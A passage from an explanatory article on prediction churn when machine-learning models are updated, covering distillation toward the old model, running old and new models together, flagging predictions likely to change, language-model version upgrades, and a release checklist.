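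Churn also affects the cost of testing. A team can compare the models on millions of unlabelled inputs and pay for labels only where they disagree. In the best case, every label favours the new model, and ten are enough to show that it is better. In the worst case, only 10 in 19 labels favour it, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that the test needs almost 1,000. But a test with 1,000 labels would succeed only about half the time, and a 95% chance of success takes about 3,900.

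### New data or a new seed

Retraining can cause churn even when the data hasn't changed. Networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with different seeds disagreed on 10.7% of test images. An engineer can measure this churn by retraining the deployed pipeline on its original data with several new seeds and comparing each copy with the deployed model. If the real update produces no more churn than these copies do, chance alone could explain the amount. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't reliably isolate the effect of new data, since training can amplify any small change, including a few new examples.

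In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) studied churn caused by changes in the training data, using nine chemistry datasets. They drew random resamples of the training molecules, trained a network on each, and compared the networks in pairs. The paired networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules.

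Averaging five networks trained on one resample with different seeds changed churn by no more than 0.6 points on eight of the nine datasets. Averaging five networks trained on different resamples cut it by 40% to 54%. Most of the churn therefore came from differences in the training data rather than the seed. A routine update would probably cause less churn, because it usually keeps the old data, whereas any two resamples had only about 40% of the dataset's molecules in common.

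### Training the new model towards the old one

Cormier and colleagues' first method replaces the training labels. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and an old model that gives a score $f(x)$, the new target is

$$\tilde y = \begin{cases}\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old model is right,}\\ \varepsilon y & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.5, a melanoma the old model scored 0.6 gets a target of 0.8, and one it scored −0.2 gets a target of 0.5. In the second case, the new model learns to correct the old model's mistake, but less forcefully.

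In tests, the method reduced churn in all nine combinations of three algorithms and three datasets, typically by about 20% and at most by 46%, while accuracy changed little. For one algorithm on Twitter data, the chance that 100 labelled disagreements would confirm an improvement rose from 42% to 87%. For another on the same data, it fell from 42% to 16%, because the new model's wins no longer outnumbered its losses by as much.

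Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, start from an explicit limit on churn:

$$\min_h\ \mathrm{risk}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(h)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $C(h)$ is a smooth version of churn that compares the two models' predicted probabilities. For an input with true class probabilities $p_y$, let the old model predict $g_y$ and the new one $h_y$. Adding the limit as a penalty of strength $\mu$ to the usual cross-entropy loss gives

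$$-\sum_y p_y\log h_y + \mu\sum_y g_y\log\frac{g_y}{h_y} = -(1+\mu)\sum_y\big[\lambda p_y+(1-\lambda)g_y\big]\log h_y + \text{constant},$$

with $\lambda = 1/(1+\mu)$. The right-hand side is an ordinary cross-entropy loss whose target is a mixture of the truth and the old model's prediction. It is smallest when

$$h = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)g.$$

Limiting churn is therefore equivalent to training the new model on a mix of the true labels and the old model's predictions, with a suitable weight $\lambda$ on the true labels. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation. With $\lambda=1$ the old model has no influence, and with $\lambda=0$ the new model only copies it. The right $\lambda$ isn't known in advance, so Jiang and colleagues try values from 0.1 to 0.9.

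In their main experiments, they trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. The table gives churn in percent for four of the 24 datasets.

| Dataset | Retraining from scratch | Starting from old weights | 2016 method | Distillation |
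| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 10.0 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Electricity | 18.2 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 9.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 32.1 | 26.9 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 45.8 | 29.1 |

Distillation had the lowest churn on all 24, though it won less consistently when the old model had only 100 training examples. Jiang and colleagues think distillation beats the 2016 method because that method ignores the old model's prediction whenever the prediction disagrees with the label. The prediction still contains useful information if the old model gave the classes nearly equal probabilities or if the label is wrong.

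Many of these models were weak. Given the upper bound on churn, 52% churn on CIFAR-10 means the old and new models had an average error rate of at least 26%. The results are good evidence for the method on small training sets, but a team with an accurate production model should expect less churn to begin with.

### Keeping both models

Adam and colleagues run the old model alongside the new one. In the simplest version, the system uses the new model's answer only when the new model is more confident than the old one. The combination can't add any losses (cases the old model got right and its replacement gets wrong), because it always gives either the old model's answer or the new model's. They also prove that the combination is at least as accurate as the new model alone if the confidence of both models and of the combination is perfectly calibrated.

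This method works for a model that is already in use. Ensembles also reduce churn, but Adam and colleagues object that the old model would have to be an ensemble too. They report that their method leads to less churn than distillation or ensembles on images, text and tables. Its drawbacks are that it requires running two models and relies on calibration, which can fail on new data, as it did for the retinopathy network.

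### Predicting which cases will change

A team that knows which predictions are likely to change can warn users or arrange a review. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models that perform about equally well can identify these predictions. They trained a set of such models on the original data and flagged every test case on which any two disagreed. They then updated the model and checked how many of the changed predictions were on flagged cases. They tried a small update, which expanded the training data from 95% of the dataset to all of it, and a large one, which expanded it from half to all.

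| Dataset | Cases flagged | Changed, small update | Of these, flagged | Changed, large update | Of these, flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| HMDA (mortgages) | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

Flagging about 5% of cases at random would catch about 5% of the changes, so near-equal models are a very good guide to small updates and a useful one to large updates. With a second type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, the flagged cases included 81% to 91% of the changes for small updates and 44% to 67% for large ones. The 68% for mortgages doesn't fit the other figures, because if 2.1% of cases were flagged and 4.2% changed, the flagged cases could include at most half of the changes.

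Prastalo and Jablonka found that even one extra retraining helps catch changed predictions. They ranked test molecules by how much the models disagreed about them. Reviewing the top 30% caught 48% to 83% of the changes when the ranking used one extra retraining and 58% to 100% when it used all ten. Reviewing a random 30% would catch 30%. (Their summary gives the higher range for one extra retraining, but their detailed results don't.)

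A single model's uncertainty was nearly as useful on some datasets. The most uncertain tenth of predictions included 21% to 47% of the changes, compared with 25% to 60% for the tenth on which models disagreed most. A team that can't train another model can start with uncertainty.

### New versions of language models

Companies that build on a commercial language model often can't choose when to replace it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes suppliers withdrawing models roughly every 12 months. New versions also differ from old ones in far more than the random seed, so many predictions are likely to change.

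Measuring this churn, like measuring refusals, requires asking the same question many times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 questions ten times each. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three versions of GPT 900 questions 50 times each. Both counted a question as changed only if its share of correct answers moved by more than chance would explain, though they used different criteria.

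| Source | Upgrade and test | Change in accuracy, points | Questions better | Questions worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cacioli | Llama 3 to 3.1, four subjects | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Cacioli | Qwen 2.5 to 3, four subjects | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
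| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Small changes in average accuracy hid much larger gains and losses. The Llama upgrade made physics answers worse and the Qwen upgrade made law answers worse, although both upgrades raised overall accuracy. The Qwen losses are less certain, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models often answered inconsistently, so accuracy on typical workloads may change less.

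Testing each question once is unreliable. For the Llama pair, this missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

How much a change harms a customer also depends on how they use the answers. The 3.9-point drop in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu's grading allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that 8% of migrations involved silent failures. In one application, the error handling hid the fact that the model was missing, and the program identified every dog as a golden retriever.

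It is hard to predict which answers will get worse when a model is updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared several warning signs in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none worked best for every task and update. On one multiple-choice test, among questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence predicted which ones it would get wrong with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. In normal use, no one knows which questions the old model answered correctly, and without that information the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63.

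One study also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three examples it discusses, only one showed a clear gain, which was 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three more problems solved. Sending every request back to the old model gives up all of the new model's improvements. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that switching back after a successful upgrade can cause many more losses than the upgrade did.

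### When the old model is wrong

The main drawback of staying close to the old model is that the new one can inherit its faults. Suppose the deployed mole classifier follows the ruler rule and gives a melanoma without a ruler only a 5% probability. The team then adds thousands of correctly labelled photographs of such melanomas. With $\lambda=0.4$, the best solution for them is

$$0.4\times 1 + 0.6\times 0.05 = 0.43.$$

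The new model still classifies these melanomas as harmless, and more photographs won't correct the error. Only a $\lambda$ above 0.47 will, and the more confident the old model was in its mistake, the higher $\lambda$ has to be. Keeping both models has a similar weakness, since a confident wrong answer from the old model can override a correct one from the new model.

A fault that appears only under shift is harder to notice. For example, the border rule and the ruler rule have zero churn on the held-out photographs but disagree on 40% of deployment photographs. Retraining from the old weights on similar photographs would keep the ruler rule. The team would see stable predictions and might take this as a sign of quality. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that low churn doesn't mean predictions are correct, and that their measure doesn't cover shifts between training and deployment.

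Preserving a model's old behaviour can also interfere with learning something new. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes this problem in classifiers that gain new classes. Its method reduces losses on the old classes but may leave the new ones poorly learned.

An engineer should stress-test the deployed model before deciding how closely the new one should match it. If the deployed model fails a test, she can train the new one on the true labels alone for that kind of input and accept the changes in predictions.

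### A release checklist

1. Before training, set limits for churn, for losses and for each stress test.
2. Save the deployed model's predictions on a fixed set of recent inputs, including unlabelled ones from every setting where people use it.
3. Retrain the old pipeline on its old data with several new seeds to find out how much churn chance produces.
4. Measure the new model's overall churn, then label a random sample of the changed predictions and count wins, losses and changes from one wrong answer to another.
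5. Measure churn and losses for each class and important subgroup. On Prastalo and Jablonka's three most imbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class changed two to four times as often as those for the common one. If overall churn is 2%, it could still be 15% in a group that makes up 5% of users.
6. Run every stress test on both models and compare them case by case. Look for failures that they share as well as new ones, because churn can't reveal a shared failure.
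7. If there are too many losses, try distillation with several values of $\lambda$, or keep both models, and repeat steps 4 to 6.
8. For a language model, run each test prompt several times and check the output with the same software that will use it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends rewriting the prompts for tasks that fail, then testing the whole current workload again.
9. Tell users which kinds of cases have changed, and keep the old model available, if possible, until the new one has proved itself in use.
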